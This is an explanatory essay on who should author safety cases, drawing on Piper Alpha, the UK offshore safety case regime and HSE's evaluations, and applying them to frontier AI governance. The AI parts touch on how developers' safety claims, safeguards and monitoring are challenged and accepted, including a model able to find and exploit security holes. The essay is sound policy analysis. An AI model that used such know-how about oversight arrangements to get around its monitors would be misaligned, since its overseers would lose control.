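# Whether developers and operators should write their own safety cases

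## What a safety case is and what it means to write one

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and reached British offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 men. Railways, defence and aviation also use safety cases. Researchers, governments and AI companies have recently taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In most of these settings, the company that wants to run the system also writes its safety case, and people have argued for decades about whether it should.

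### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds: which system, who can use it, with what safeguards, and for how long. The objective, which safety engineers usually call the top claim, is the statement of safety that the whole document has to establish. An author seldom proves a top claim directly, and instead splits it into narrower sub-claims and supports each with evidence. The argument explains why the evidence establishes the sub-claims and why the sub-claims together establish the top claim.

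A short safety case for a chatbot might look like this. The scope and top claim follow a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, but the test results are invented.

- Scope: anyone with a free account can use the model, and staff follow up suspected misuse. The case lapses after a year's worth of improvement in tools and prompting, or once further training exceeds 10% of the original computation.
- Top claim: the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
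- Sub-claim 1: the model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon. Test result: 2 of 30 novices with the model completed a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work, and so did 2 of 30 with only a search engine.
- Sub-claim 2: the model cannot break into a well-defended computer network on its own. Test result: no successes in 40 attempts on simulated networks.

The list has claims and evidence but hardly any argument connecting them. Forty failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 7%. Neither test comes close to showing that a probability is as low as one in ten million. To get from the results to the top claim, the author has to argue that the stand-in task resembles the real one, that the testers drew out everything the model can do, and that weapons and break-ins are the only plausible ways for this model to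 kill a thousand people. Another author might have listed a third way and found that no test covered it.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the established field of safety assurance, object to work on AI that leaves out the argument connecting evidence to a safety claim. They point to a published framework in which evidence sits directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. The UK Ministry of Defence definition they use calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", and test results alone do not meet it.

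A safety case differs from other safety paperwork in two more ways. First, it concerns outcomes, so a developer cannot complete one just by showing that it ran the best available tests or followed its own safety policy. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case must also justify the policy, for instance by explaining why a model below the company's capability threshold is safe enough to release. Second, the author bears the burden of proof, so readers should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

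The miniature uses what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument: the model is safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. This argument no longer works for some models in some fields. In September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every step. Sub-claim 2 would be false for such a model. Whoever writes its safety case would have to argue that safeguards hold or that the model will not use these abilities, and both arguments depend heavily on details of training and monitoring that outsiders rarely see.

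Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to run from the start of development to the system's retirement, whereas much of the AI literature treats it as a document for the moment of release. They compare AI systems with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design; tests on the finished engine are one step among many. If the same is true of AI, much of the evidence is produced during design and training, and someone has to be there to record it.

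### Prescriptive rules and goal-setting rules

A state can regulate dangerous machinery without safety cases by prescribing specific precautions. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a seminar paper by an official in the Australian government's offshore safety section, gives the example of Britain's 1965 rules on power presses. After anyone set the tools on a press, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule in minutes. Many people credited these rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone isolated the cause and believes that active enforcement had much to do with it.

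Goal-setting rules state the required result and let the company decide how to achieve it. Wilkinson's example is a line from the Factories Act 1961: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory owner has to work out which parts are dangerous and what sort of fence will do.

Prescriptive regulation is weak because the rule-writer must understand the hazard in advance. A company can follow every rule and never look for dangers the rules missed. Buhl and colleagues recount that critics made this complaint about design rules in energy, petrochemicals and transport after a run of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. In British practice, the goal is to reduce risk to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable". Companies can take cost into account in judging what is reasonable, but the greater the risk,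 the more they must spend on controlling it. They must then show that they have reached the goal. For offshore oil and gas, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require a company to show, among other things, that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken suitable measures to control them.

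Goal-setting is appealing for AI because the systems change faster than rules can, and nobody yet knows which safeguards are enough. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn the arguments in AI safety cases into fixed standards, because that would give up the flexibility that led regulators to adopt safety cases.

An offshore safety case becomes a set of fixed rules once the regulator accepts it. The 2015 Regulations require the company to follow the procedures in its accepted case that may affect people's health and safety or the environment, and a company that breaches this duty can face criminal proceedings. Wilkinson describes this as an unusual form of prescription, because the operator has prescribed for itself. So whoever writes a safety case is both describing a system and drafting the rules by which inspectors will later judge the company, and can make those rules strict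 or loose.

Wilkinson distinguishes all this from self-regulation, in which an organisation polices itself without direct intervention from a regulator. A safety case regime includes some self-regulation, but Wilkinson thinks it works only with a competent, independent regulator that has adequate legal powers.

### Five jobs inside "authorship"

The statement that a company "writes its own safety case" runs together five jobs, and different people can do them.

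The author of a safety case is whoever chooses its claims, selects the evidence and writes the argument. This work is separate from gathering the evidence, which involves running tests, inspecting equipment and collecting records of failures. Even if the tests were done honestly, the author can slant the argument by leaving out unfavourable results. If a company hires consultants to write its case and they decide which hazards to include, the consultants are the authors, even if the company's name is on the cover.

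Owning a safety case means adopting it, acting on it and answering for it. The owner need not have written any of it. Challenging a safety case means searching it for errors and omissions. Accepting it means formally deciding that it is good enough for operation to start or continue. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which a developer produces the case, a reviewer checks it and a decision-maker acts on it. They note that one body, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews and decides.

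An operator is the company that runs a hazardous installation. A duty holder is the company legally required to prepare the safety case and follow it. Under the 2015 Regulations, the duty holder for an installation that produces oil or gas is its operator. For other installations, such as mobile drilling rigs, it is the "owner", defined as whoever controls the rig's operation. A developer is the company that trains a frontier AI model and usually also runs it.

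The table shows who does each job in three settings. The nuclear row covers the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff respond to the applicant's safety evaluation by writing their own. The AI row is based on OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs.

| Setting | Gathers evidence | Drafts | Owns | Challenges | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore oil | Operator and independent verifier | Operator | Operator, as duty holder | Verifier and regulator | Regulator |
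| US nuclear licensing | Applicant | Applicant; NRC staff write a separate evaluation | Licensee | NRC staff | NRC |
| Frontier AI developer (OpenAI) | Developer | Developer's staff | Senior leaders responsible for the run | Another member of staff | Senior leaders, each with a veto |

The operator of an offshore production platform must send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before operation starts, unless the regulator allows a shorter period, and may not start until the regulator accepts it. For oil and gas, the regulator is the Health and Safety Executive acting jointly with the Secretary of State. The regulator can later order revisions, and if it finds them unacceptable, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must then stop operating. An outside verifier checks the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, and may not examine anything it has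 been responsible for. However, the operator sets up the verification scheme, and the verifier reports to the operator.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI presented its guidelines as early steps and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes the procedure in the guidelines. Once the safety case for a training run is complete, another employee looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must respond to this report before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run.

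This does divide the work, but every job stays inside the company, and one person can hold two of them. A second Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), includes the research head or vice-president in charge of the run among the leaders who answer for the case, with consequences for their performance reviews. It also lists that post among those with a veto, so the same executive owns the case and helps to accept it.

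Decisions to release a model have followed a similar pattern. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as it stood in 2025, an internal group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders approved or rejected the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversaw them. Outsiders have since gained a role in challenging the developer's safety claims. In November 2026 OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working within the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Outsiders have not gained a similar role in accepting those claims. OpenAI says it wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, and until Congress does, no US federal regulator plays the role that the Health and Safety Executive plays offshore. Anthropic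 also writes its own periodic risk reports, which argue how large the catastrophic risks from its models are.

### The dispute

The argument for letting companies write their own safety cases starts from what they know. Wilkinson argues that an operator "will always know [the installation] better than any regulator". The operator is there every day, which a regulator can never be. Wilkinson combines this with the principle that those who create a risk must control it, which has guided British safety law since the 1970s.

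One objection to developers and operators writing their own safety cases is that they have a conflict of interest. An operator earns nothing from a platform it isn't allowed to run, and a developer earns nothing from a model it isn't allowed to release, so each gains from concluding that its system is safe, whether or not that is true. Koch (2026), a former insider at a frontier AI company who now helps whistleblowers, argues in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of staff that October exposed the danger of letting such companies do so. OpenAI has said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns.

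Both arguments are stronger for AI than for oil. Offshore, the holder of the petroleum licence appoints an operator, and engineering contractors commonly design and build the platform. Each firm has part of the relevant knowledge and its own reputation and liabilities to protect. An AI developer is usually both designer and operator. It chose the training data, built the safeguards, runs the model for its customers and collects the revenue. Different organisations can also hold these roles. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from the services that host models and the organisations that offer them to end users, and a developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone with enough hardware operate it. But no other company has comparable knowledge of a model that the developer keeps to itself.

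The two sides often fail to answer each other because their arguments are about different jobs. The company's superior knowledge is a reason for it to gather the evidence, and its responsibility for the risk is a reason for it to own the case. Its stake in the outcome is a reason for someone else to decide whether to accept the case, as British offshore law already requires. Drafting is the contested job, because the author needs inside knowledge to see which claims matter, but a commercial stake can influence which ones the author picks.

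## Why the Cullen inquiry made operators write their own safety cases

British offshore law made operators write their own safety cases because of the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster. Lord Cullen, the senior Scottish judge who led the inquiry, found that the company running the platform had held reports predicting the disaster and had not acted on them. He still recommended that operators, not the state, analyse the hazards of their installations and write the safety cases.

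### The fire and the rules in force

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, run by Occidental. On the night of 6 July 1988, as Cullen recounted in a speech thirty years later, workers tried to start a spare pump that fed condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas, into the oil export line. They didn't know that someone had removed a relief valve from the pump's delivery pipe and replaced it with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The condensate escaped and exploded. The blast knocked down a wall and started a large oil fire, and within an hour and a half several gas risers, the pipes that connect a platform to gas pipelines on the seabed, had burst. The Loss Prevention Bulletin puts the flames at about 200 metres high and the peak energy release at roughly three times the United Kingdom's rate of energy consumption. The disaster killed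 165 of the 226 people on board and two crew members of a rescue craft.

Two routine procedures had failed. The outgoing shift had not told the incoming one about the missing valve. The permit-to-work system, which requires crews to get written authorisation before working on equipment, had not kept the pump out of use. Cullen found that Occidental's staff ran that system "routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

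The government set up the inquiry a week after the fire. It sat for 180 days and heard from most of the survivors, although none of the platform's senior managers had lived to give evidence. Cullen's report came out in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted them all.

The safety law in force in 1988 also arose from an accident. In 1967 the inquiry into the sinking of the drilling rig Sea Gem pointed out that the state could punish unsafe operation only by revoking a licence. Barrell, the first head of the offshore division that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set up after the Cullen report, recounts in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that Parliament passed an Act in 1971 and that detailed regulations on construction, emergency procedures and operational safety followed. Each installation also needed a certificate of fitness from an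 approved certifying body, and Department of Energy inspectors visited to check compliance. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the result as one set of rigid regulations for every installation, enforced by inspection.

Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, told the Commons in its debate on Cullen's report that there had been only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster (Hansard, 1990). He quoted Cullen's finding that they were "inadequately trained, guided and led". The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the department had doubled its inspectors to 60 since 1980. He also said that Cullen had not questioned how well the inspections worked in their own terms, which is hard to reconcile with the words Dobson quoted.

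Better staffing alone would probably not have been enough. The inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the department had successfully prosecuted Occidental. Cullen thought the regime focused too little on how the company managed safety between visits.

### Cullen's argument

Cullen's case for operator-written assessments starts from the observation that major accidents often come from several faults coinciding, and that the same combination is unlikely to recur. A rule against the last combination therefore offers little protection against the next, so someone has to search each installation for the ways it could fail. His lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) contrasts two laws that followed disasters. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later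 a single rule dealt with the defect by requiring every mine seam to have at least two outlets. After the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the toxic release at Seveso in Italy two years later, the law instead made companies look for their own hazards.

Detailed rules can also discourage that search. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's criticism that the regulations imposed solutions when they should have set objectives, and that compliance was taking precedence over wider safety. At Piper Alpha, for example, Occidental had envisaged remote but very dangerous events such as a riser rupture, according to *Formal Safety Assessment of Offshore Structures* (Jongebloed, Wardenier and Vrouwenvelder, 1992), a Dutch report that relies heavily on chapter 17 of Cullen's. But neither Occidental nor the law required anyone to assess these events systematically, so a company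 could satisfy the inspectors without working out what a riser fire would do.

Cullen's Recommendation 17(i) was that the principal regulations should set objectives, but he expected some precise requirements to remain. The government had already introduced one after the disaster, when it required operators to fit emergency shutdown valves on pipelines at specified locations, whatever the cost.

In March 1991, Wakeham told the Commons that, in Cullen's view, a regulator cannot take direct responsibility for the continuing management of safety, which "is and remains in the hands of the operators" (Hansard, 1991). The regulator's job was to probe the operator's assessment, audit its monitoring and test the results. Cullen built on a principle from the Robens committee's 1972 report, that those who create a risk must control it.

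This argument is about control, whereas Wilkinson's point is that the operator knows its installation best. An operator could pass much of its knowledge to an outside author through documents, interviews and site visits, but it would still have to run the platform itself. The outside author could describe a sound permit system but couldn't make the night shift follow it. If the assessment is meant to change how a company behaves, the people who must behave differently need to take part in the analysis.

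Cullen concluded that every company should carry out a formal safety assessment "to assure itself that its operations are safe" (paragraph 17.35 of his report, quoted in Wendes, 1992, *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases*). The assessment finds and evaluates hazards, and the safety case is the resulting document. "Only secondarily", Cullen wrote, "is it a matter of demonstrating this to the regulatory body." He added that the workforce and the public could legitimately expect such a demonstration, and that it gave the regulator a sound basis for control. But if a safety case is primarily for the company itself, one that outsiders write to win approval misses its main purpose, even if everything in it is true.

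This reasoning alone would support a regime in which the regulator reads the case but never formally accepts it. Britain already had such a regime on land, where the 1984 regulations for hazardous chemical sites required companies to send HSE written safety reports. HSE could demand improvements but did not formally approve the reports. An official advisory committee had warned in 1979 that strongly interventionist licensing tends to transfer responsibility from the operator to the licensing body. Cullen nevertheless recommended formal acceptance offshore because of the particular hazards there.

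Some complained that this went further than the onshore rules. Barrell thought they had misunderstood Cullen. Onshore reports only had to give information, whereas an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. It would be inconsistent to require a demonstration and then decline to judge it. Offshore workers also deserved the extra assurance because they were isolated and close to the hazard.

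The committee's worry still applies, though, because an operator that cannot start production without the regulator's agreement has a strong reason to write its case to satisfy the regulator. The law guards against a transfer of responsibility mainly by making the operator criminally liable for breaching its accepted case. Cullen called the arrangement "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

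### What operators and unions wanted

The operators had asked for something similar. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity* (1990), the UK Offshore Operators Association asked the inquiry, in its final submission, for a single safety authority to replace the four bodies then responsible. It wanted the state to audit operators' management systems as well as inspect their platforms. BP and Conoco had already used formal safety assessment on major projects before the inquiry reported, and Norway had required a risk evaluation since 1976 for platforms with living quarters next to drilling or production.

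Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had based his recommendations on the industry's existing best practice. That made them easier to carry out, but it also meant that the regulated companies favoured much of the new regime, so their support is weak evidence that it would constrain them.

The unions and the Labour Party wanted HSE to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, and Cullen agreed, "on balance". Energy Voice notes that some people saw a conflict of interest in one department overseeing both production and safety. Wakeham said, however, that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production first, and had not based the transfer on a lack of independence. Wakeham was defending his own department, but any member could check his account against the report.

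Cullen was more reserved about trade unions. Since 1989 the whole offshore workforce had elected its safety representatives, while on land recognised unions could appoint them. Labour members argued that a representative backed by a union would have more power to challenge an employer. Cullen wrote in paragraph 21.83 that union appointments "could be of some benefit", but he said that industrial relations lay outside his remit. In paragraph 21.85 he pointed to the small number of union members offshore, the limited recognition of unions and the complicated mix of contractors. He preferred to keep the 1989 arrangements and review them after two years.

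The dispute matters to the question of who should write safety cases because the argument for operators rests on what they know, and the workforce holds much of that knowledge. Wilkinson observes that workers know what happens in practice, and why. The people who used Piper Alpha's permit system were better placed than head office to see how casually others treated it. But workers had reason to keep quiet. Chris Mullin, a Labour MP, told the Commons that contract workers who asked questions, even about safety, feared finding "not required back" on their files. Wakeham answered that anyone with evidence of victimisation should send it in. In 1993, a Glasgow professor took up the same complaint in The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* and described the industry's resistance to a union role in safety.

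Parliament acted on part of this in 1992 by making it unfair to dismiss an offshore worker for carrying out the duties of a safety representative. Operators also had to consult the workforce on key elements of the safety case, normally through the platform's safety committee, but the workforce had no power to block the case.

### What the law required

Cullen's first recommendation was to require operators to submit a safety case for each of their installations. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put this into law. Under them, as under today's rules, the duty holder prepares the case and may not operate until the regulator accepts it. Existing installations had until November 1993 to submit a case and until November 1995 to have one accepted. The case had to address the major hazards and show that the company's management system would secure compliance with safety law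 and that the company had proper arrangements for auditing that system.

New regulations in 2005 and 2015 still left companies to write their own safety cases. The 2005 version replaced routine resubmission every three years with a thorough review by the operator at least every five. The 2015 version followed a European directive prompted by the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. It extended the case to cover major environmental damage, made HSE share acceptance with the government's energy department, and required a corporate policy on preventing major accidents. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, count 17 regulations in the original set and 41 in the latest.

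The regulations set no limit on the use of consultants, but the operator or owner remains responsible for preparing the safety case. Chapter 17 drew on experience on land. Jongebloed and colleagues report that operators' own staff wrote most of the safety cases there. Consultants did specialised work, such as modelling how a fire or gas cloud would spread, particularly for smaller companies.

BP found this division hard to maintain. According to Wendes, who worked on the company's response to the inquiry, BP had to assess 28 installations at once while the whole industry was short of experts. It wanted the people running each platform to "own" its case, but to work quickly it needed a central team, which grew to about 30 full-time staff in 1991. At one point BP had about eight months to complete evacuation studies for 25 installations. It later moved the work to the platforms and cut the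 central team to four, but still expected to need four consultancies working in parallel to meet the deadlines. BP resisted software that would produce risk figures without showing how it calculated them, because the company's staff had to understand the hazards.

Cullen's principle that a safety case should assure the company first and the regulator second was already weakening before the regulations came into force. Wendes admitted that this order had "been difficult to keep" because BP was constantly trying to predict what the regulator would require.

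A quarter of a century later, Thompson and Taylor thought the slippage had gone much further. They describe safety cases of more than 800 pages, with over 100 on the management system alone. The regulator expects each case to contain everything its specialists need, from electrical to corrosion engineers, so the document gets longer and less useful to the people on the platform. Thompson and Taylor, who are consultants themselves, ask whether producing such documents reduces risk or simply keeps consultants in well-paid work. They want to keep the regime but suggest a shorter version for the workforce. They draw on professional experience, not a survey. If they are right, operators are still the legal authors of their safety cases, but their own staff hardly use them.

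Regulations made in 1996 introduced the current outside check on equipment, called verification, to replace the old certificates of fitness. The operator lists the installation's safety-critical elements, which include parts that could cause a major accident and parts meant to prevent one or limit its effects, such as fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves. The operator must let the verifier comment on the list, and the verifier must either draw up the scheme of examination or advise the operator on it. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has about the list or the scheme. The verifier then examines whether the equipment is suitable and in good condition.

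A verifier would therefore have good reason to object if an operator left the fire pumps off the list. But verification covers only hardware, so the verifier does not decide whether the whole safety case is convincing, whether supervisors enforce the permit system, or whether the company was right to reject a further safeguard.

### The warnings Occidental had

The facts of Piper Alpha are awkward for Cullen's recommendation, because Occidental already knew that its platform was vulnerable to the kind of fire that occurred. In 1986, as Cullen recounted in his 2018 speech, consultants told the company that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight, and that the gas pipelines would take hours to depressurise. In 1987 a member of its own loss prevention department pointed to an even greater danger to the people on board. Early in 1988, a few months before the disaster,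 the facilities engineering manager advised that a fire with a large supply of fuel could destroy the platform's structural integrity within 10 to 15 minutes.

Piper Alpha's management did not expect a disaster. It had rejected fireproofing for the structure and subsea isolation valves, which can cut off the gas at the seabed, because it considered both impractical. It relied on emergency shutdown valves and a limited water deluge system, and the first explosion made both useless. Management had made no systematic assessment of the danger and had what Cullen called "merely a qualitative opinion".

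Occidental had also had a warning about its procedures. Nine months before the disaster, a rigger died during a lifting job after the night shift improvised without an additional permit or information it needed from the day shift. Occidental's internal inquiry did not examine the quality of handovers, and the changes that followed did not last. The Department of Energy also investigated, and the company was prosecuted and fined. The same weaknesses in permits and handovers contributed to the disaster.

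This weakens the argument from knowledge. If the party with the best information writes the best assessment, Occidental should have written a good one. Outsiders wrote one of the three reports, and they had evidently learned enough about the platform to see the danger. An independent author with the same reports would have had less reason to dismiss them, because it would not have had to pay for the valves.

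Defenders of the regime can reply that in 1988 nobody had to bring these reports together or answer them. The duty to write a safety case was meant to make operators use such knowledge in their decisions. A case for Piper Alpha would have had to list a riser fire among the major hazards and show that the emergency systems could survive a severe accident. A shutdown system that the first explosion could disable would have been hard to defend. Under the 1992 Regulations, a regulator would also have read the case and could have refused to accept it.

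The company would also have had to justify rejecting the subsea valves. The law lets a company consider cost, but under a 1949 judgment by Lord Justice Asquith, it may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The company must compare the two before any accident happens. An unsupported opinion that subsea valves were impractical would not have met that test.

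Wilkinson gives an example of the duty working in this way. An operator had modified a 1970s platform to take an additional pipeline. While preparing the safety case, its staff realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and the company spent about £6 million fixing the problem. Occidental, by contrast, already knew of the danger and had rejected a safeguard against it. Writing a safety case is a good way to find overlooked dangers, but it is less certain to reverse a decision like Occidental's, because the company that rejected the safeguard also estimates the risk and the cost. Wendes warned in 1992 that risk figures can look authoritative while readers quickly lose sight of the many assumptions behind them.

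## Whether writing the case made operators safer

The platform that gained £6 million of new pipework is only one success. Letting operators write their own safety cases is worthwhile only if similar improvements happened across the industry. That depends on whether operators find hazards they had missed, whether they then change the installation, and whether staff use the document afterwards. Any of these can happen without the others, since an operator can find a hazard and not fix it, or fix it and never open the document again.

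Wilkinson thinks the main benefit "comes from the process that the operator has to go through", and that the document matters less. If he is right, the regime could be worth having even if nobody on the platform reads the safety case. But crews change, and new staff need some way to learn why a precaution is there.

### The 1995 evaluation

The fullest evidence is in HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE ran the regime it was evaluating, so it commissioned a research company at Aberdeen University to do three of the five studies. To encourage frank answers, the researchers chose which companies took part and didn't tell HSE the companies' names.

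| Study | Carried out by | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' views | Aberdeen | 78 interviews at 21 duty holders and 4 contractors |
| Workers' views | Aberdeen | 1,102 questionnaires, mostly from heliports |
| Costs | Aberdeen | Figures from 19 duty holders |
| Results of HSE's assessments | HSE | Its records up to March 1995 |
| Change in risk | HSE | Risk calculations in 13 safety cases |

### Finding hazards

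Managers told the Aberdeen researchers that preparing the case had revealed risks they had not known about. They gave much of the credit to quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often each kind of accident will happen and how many people it will kill. One manager said that the Regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". According to Wilkinson, some operators had never systematically analysed how their installation was designed, built and run. One of them, anticipating the Regulations, built a separate platform for its living quarters and linked it to the rest by a 70-metre bridge. It based the bridge's length on the predicted effects of a burst riser, the failure that engulfed Piper Alpha.

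HSE's assessors then found further problems in cases that operators had finished. They questioned whether one floating platform's moorings could fail catastrophically, and its operator replaced six mooring lines. They found "fundamental flaws" in the risk assessment for a drilling rig, and the company had to redo much of the work. Another rig owner could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, so it withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig in British waters.

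By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent companies 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. In a sample of cases, only about 10% of notes led to a tangible improvement in equipment or management. The rest led to clearer explanations or extra information. The low figure could mean that operators had already dealt with most of the serious hazards, or that assessors spent much of their time on paperwork. HSE suggested that its scrutiny did at least as much good indirectly, because companies that expected hard questions fixed problems before submitting their cases. This is plausible, but HSE acknowledged that it could not readily measure the effect.

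Most companies had hired contractors to do the quantitative risk assessment, the part of the work most likely to reveal an unknown hazard. Many later moved away from contractors, partly because in-house specialists understood the company better and were still there to answer questions after delivering the report. This is the evaluation's closest comparison of inside and outside authors, and it favours insiders. However, it only records which group managers preferred, and nobody checked which group found more hazards.

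Judging by the interviews and examples, many operators probably learned something important from preparing their cases. The same evidence shows that operators' own searches for hazards were often incomplete.

### Changing the installation

Companies changed their installations. The 19 duty holders in the cost study reported that the Regulations led them to spend or commit £971 million between 1992 and 1995. About £780 million went on physical work and £135 million on preparing the cases. They spent £202 million on temporary refuges, where a crew can shelter from fire and smoke, and £121 million on moving or separating living quarters. Another £78 million went on shutdown valves, including subsea isolation valves of the kind Occidental had dismissed as impractical.

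The researchers estimated the cost to the whole industry at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast. The benefits that companies could put a price on came to less than £20 million. All the companies said there were other benefits, such as fewer accidents and less lost production. HSE had expected the benefits to build up slowly.

HSE estimated the change in risk from 13 safety cases that gave figures for before and after the planned improvements. It combined each person's annual chance of being killed with the number of people who worked on the installation. The expected number of deaths across the 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall, and the other ten together for about half a death a year. The highest individual risk was on a small platform that normally had no crew, and the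 planned work there did not change it.

Both sets of figures are predictions by operators and their contractors, and the second set assumed that the companies would finish the planned work and that it would perform as expected. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. This is true of an error that affects both figures equally, such as a wrong estimate of how often pipes leak, but not of an overestimate of how much a new fire wall helps.

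The starting figure may also be too high. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce. If the rest of the industry had been equally dangerous, about 50 people would have died each year, the equivalent of a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Nothing close to that happened between 1989 and 1995. Either these installations were far more dangerous than average, or the calculations exaggerated the original risk.

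Risk calculations could also become an argument for doing nothing. Wilkinson describes a gas platform where the main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters. A quantitative assessment concluded that no modification was warranted. Engineers using their ordinary judgement disagreed, and the platform got stronger blast walls and pipe supports, and a system that releases the gas pressure automatically.

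### What the evaluation could not separate

Every existing installation had to submit a safety case by the same date, so HSE had no comparison group and acknowledged that it could not say what would have happened without the Regulations. Other factors could also have reduced risk. The disaster had frightened the industry, and by the end of 1992 the companies in the cost study had spent £465 million on emergency shutdown valves, which the government had required separately. The three old platforms with the largest fall in risk were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons.

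Nine of the 21 duty holders said the Regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to the Cullen report. The two influences are hard to separate because some companies had acted early, knowing the Regulations were coming.

Even with a good comparison group, the study would have tested the whole regime. Operators wrote the cases, but they also knew that a regulator would read them and could stop production. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would have to compare operators that wrote their own cases with similar operators under the same regulator that hired outsiders to do it. The evaluation did not attempt this. The £780 million is therefore good evidence that the regime led to physical changes, but weak evidence that operators made them because they had written the cases themselves.

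### Later evidence

Wilkinson says that the ultimate test is whether major accidents become less frequent, but that they are too rare for anyone to tell early on. Suppose that, before the regime, Britain could expect a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha once every 20 years on average. Even if nothing improved, there would be about a 22% chance of going 30 years without another. Three decades without such a disaster are therefore encouraging, but could be due to luck.

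A follow-up study in 1999 was also favourable, according to Wilkinson. Twenty years later, HSE reviewed the regime again. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) reports that 20 of 21 duty holders, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. On this evidence, the review concluded that the regime was still "fit for purpose".

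The near-unanimity of three groups with different interests is some evidence. But the samples were tiny, and trade associations and a safety body had passed the survey on to their own members. Many respondents had probably never worked under any other system. They also gave an opinion about the best method, which doesn't show that risk had fallen. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) relies on the same surveys and gives no counts of accidents or leaks.

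Leaks of oil and gas would be a better measure, because they are much more common than disasters and every large gas fire starts with a leak. HSE accepted the first safety cases at different times up to November 1995, so a researcher could compare leaks on installations whose operators finished their improvements early with leaks on those whose operators finished late. This comparison would still not isolate the effect of authorship, but it would use events instead of models and opinions.

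### Using the document

The claim that staff use the safety case has the least support. In 1995 more than 90% of workers could pick out a correct definition of a safety case, but over a fifth thought that HSE was responsible for producing it. Few had helped prepare one, and few safety representatives regularly used their rights over the safety case, beyond reading it. The requirement for an accepted case made 72% of workers more confident, by their own account, that someone was managing the risks, but workers can feel this without having read the case.

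By 2018 Thompson and Taylor thought that safety cases risked staying "unused and unread by most of the workforce". They point out that a case must cover even room temperature, windows and lavatories, which matter to the crew but have little to do with explosions. They also ask that a safety case describe the management system the workforce really uses, instead of an idealised one written to match the regulator's assessment templates. Their request suggests that some operators are probably describing a system they don't follow. They still say it is "widely accepted" that writing a case during design reduces the risk of a major accident, though they give no data.

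Only one duty holder in the 2019 review disagreed with the majority, describing a "safety case that few people read". Burger gave this remark little weight because no other answer to that question was like it. But the review also reports a general feeling in workshops and interviews that safety cases were still growing and becoming less usable.

The safety case is also not a reliable guide to the state of the installation. Wilkinson reports that inspectors found well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were.

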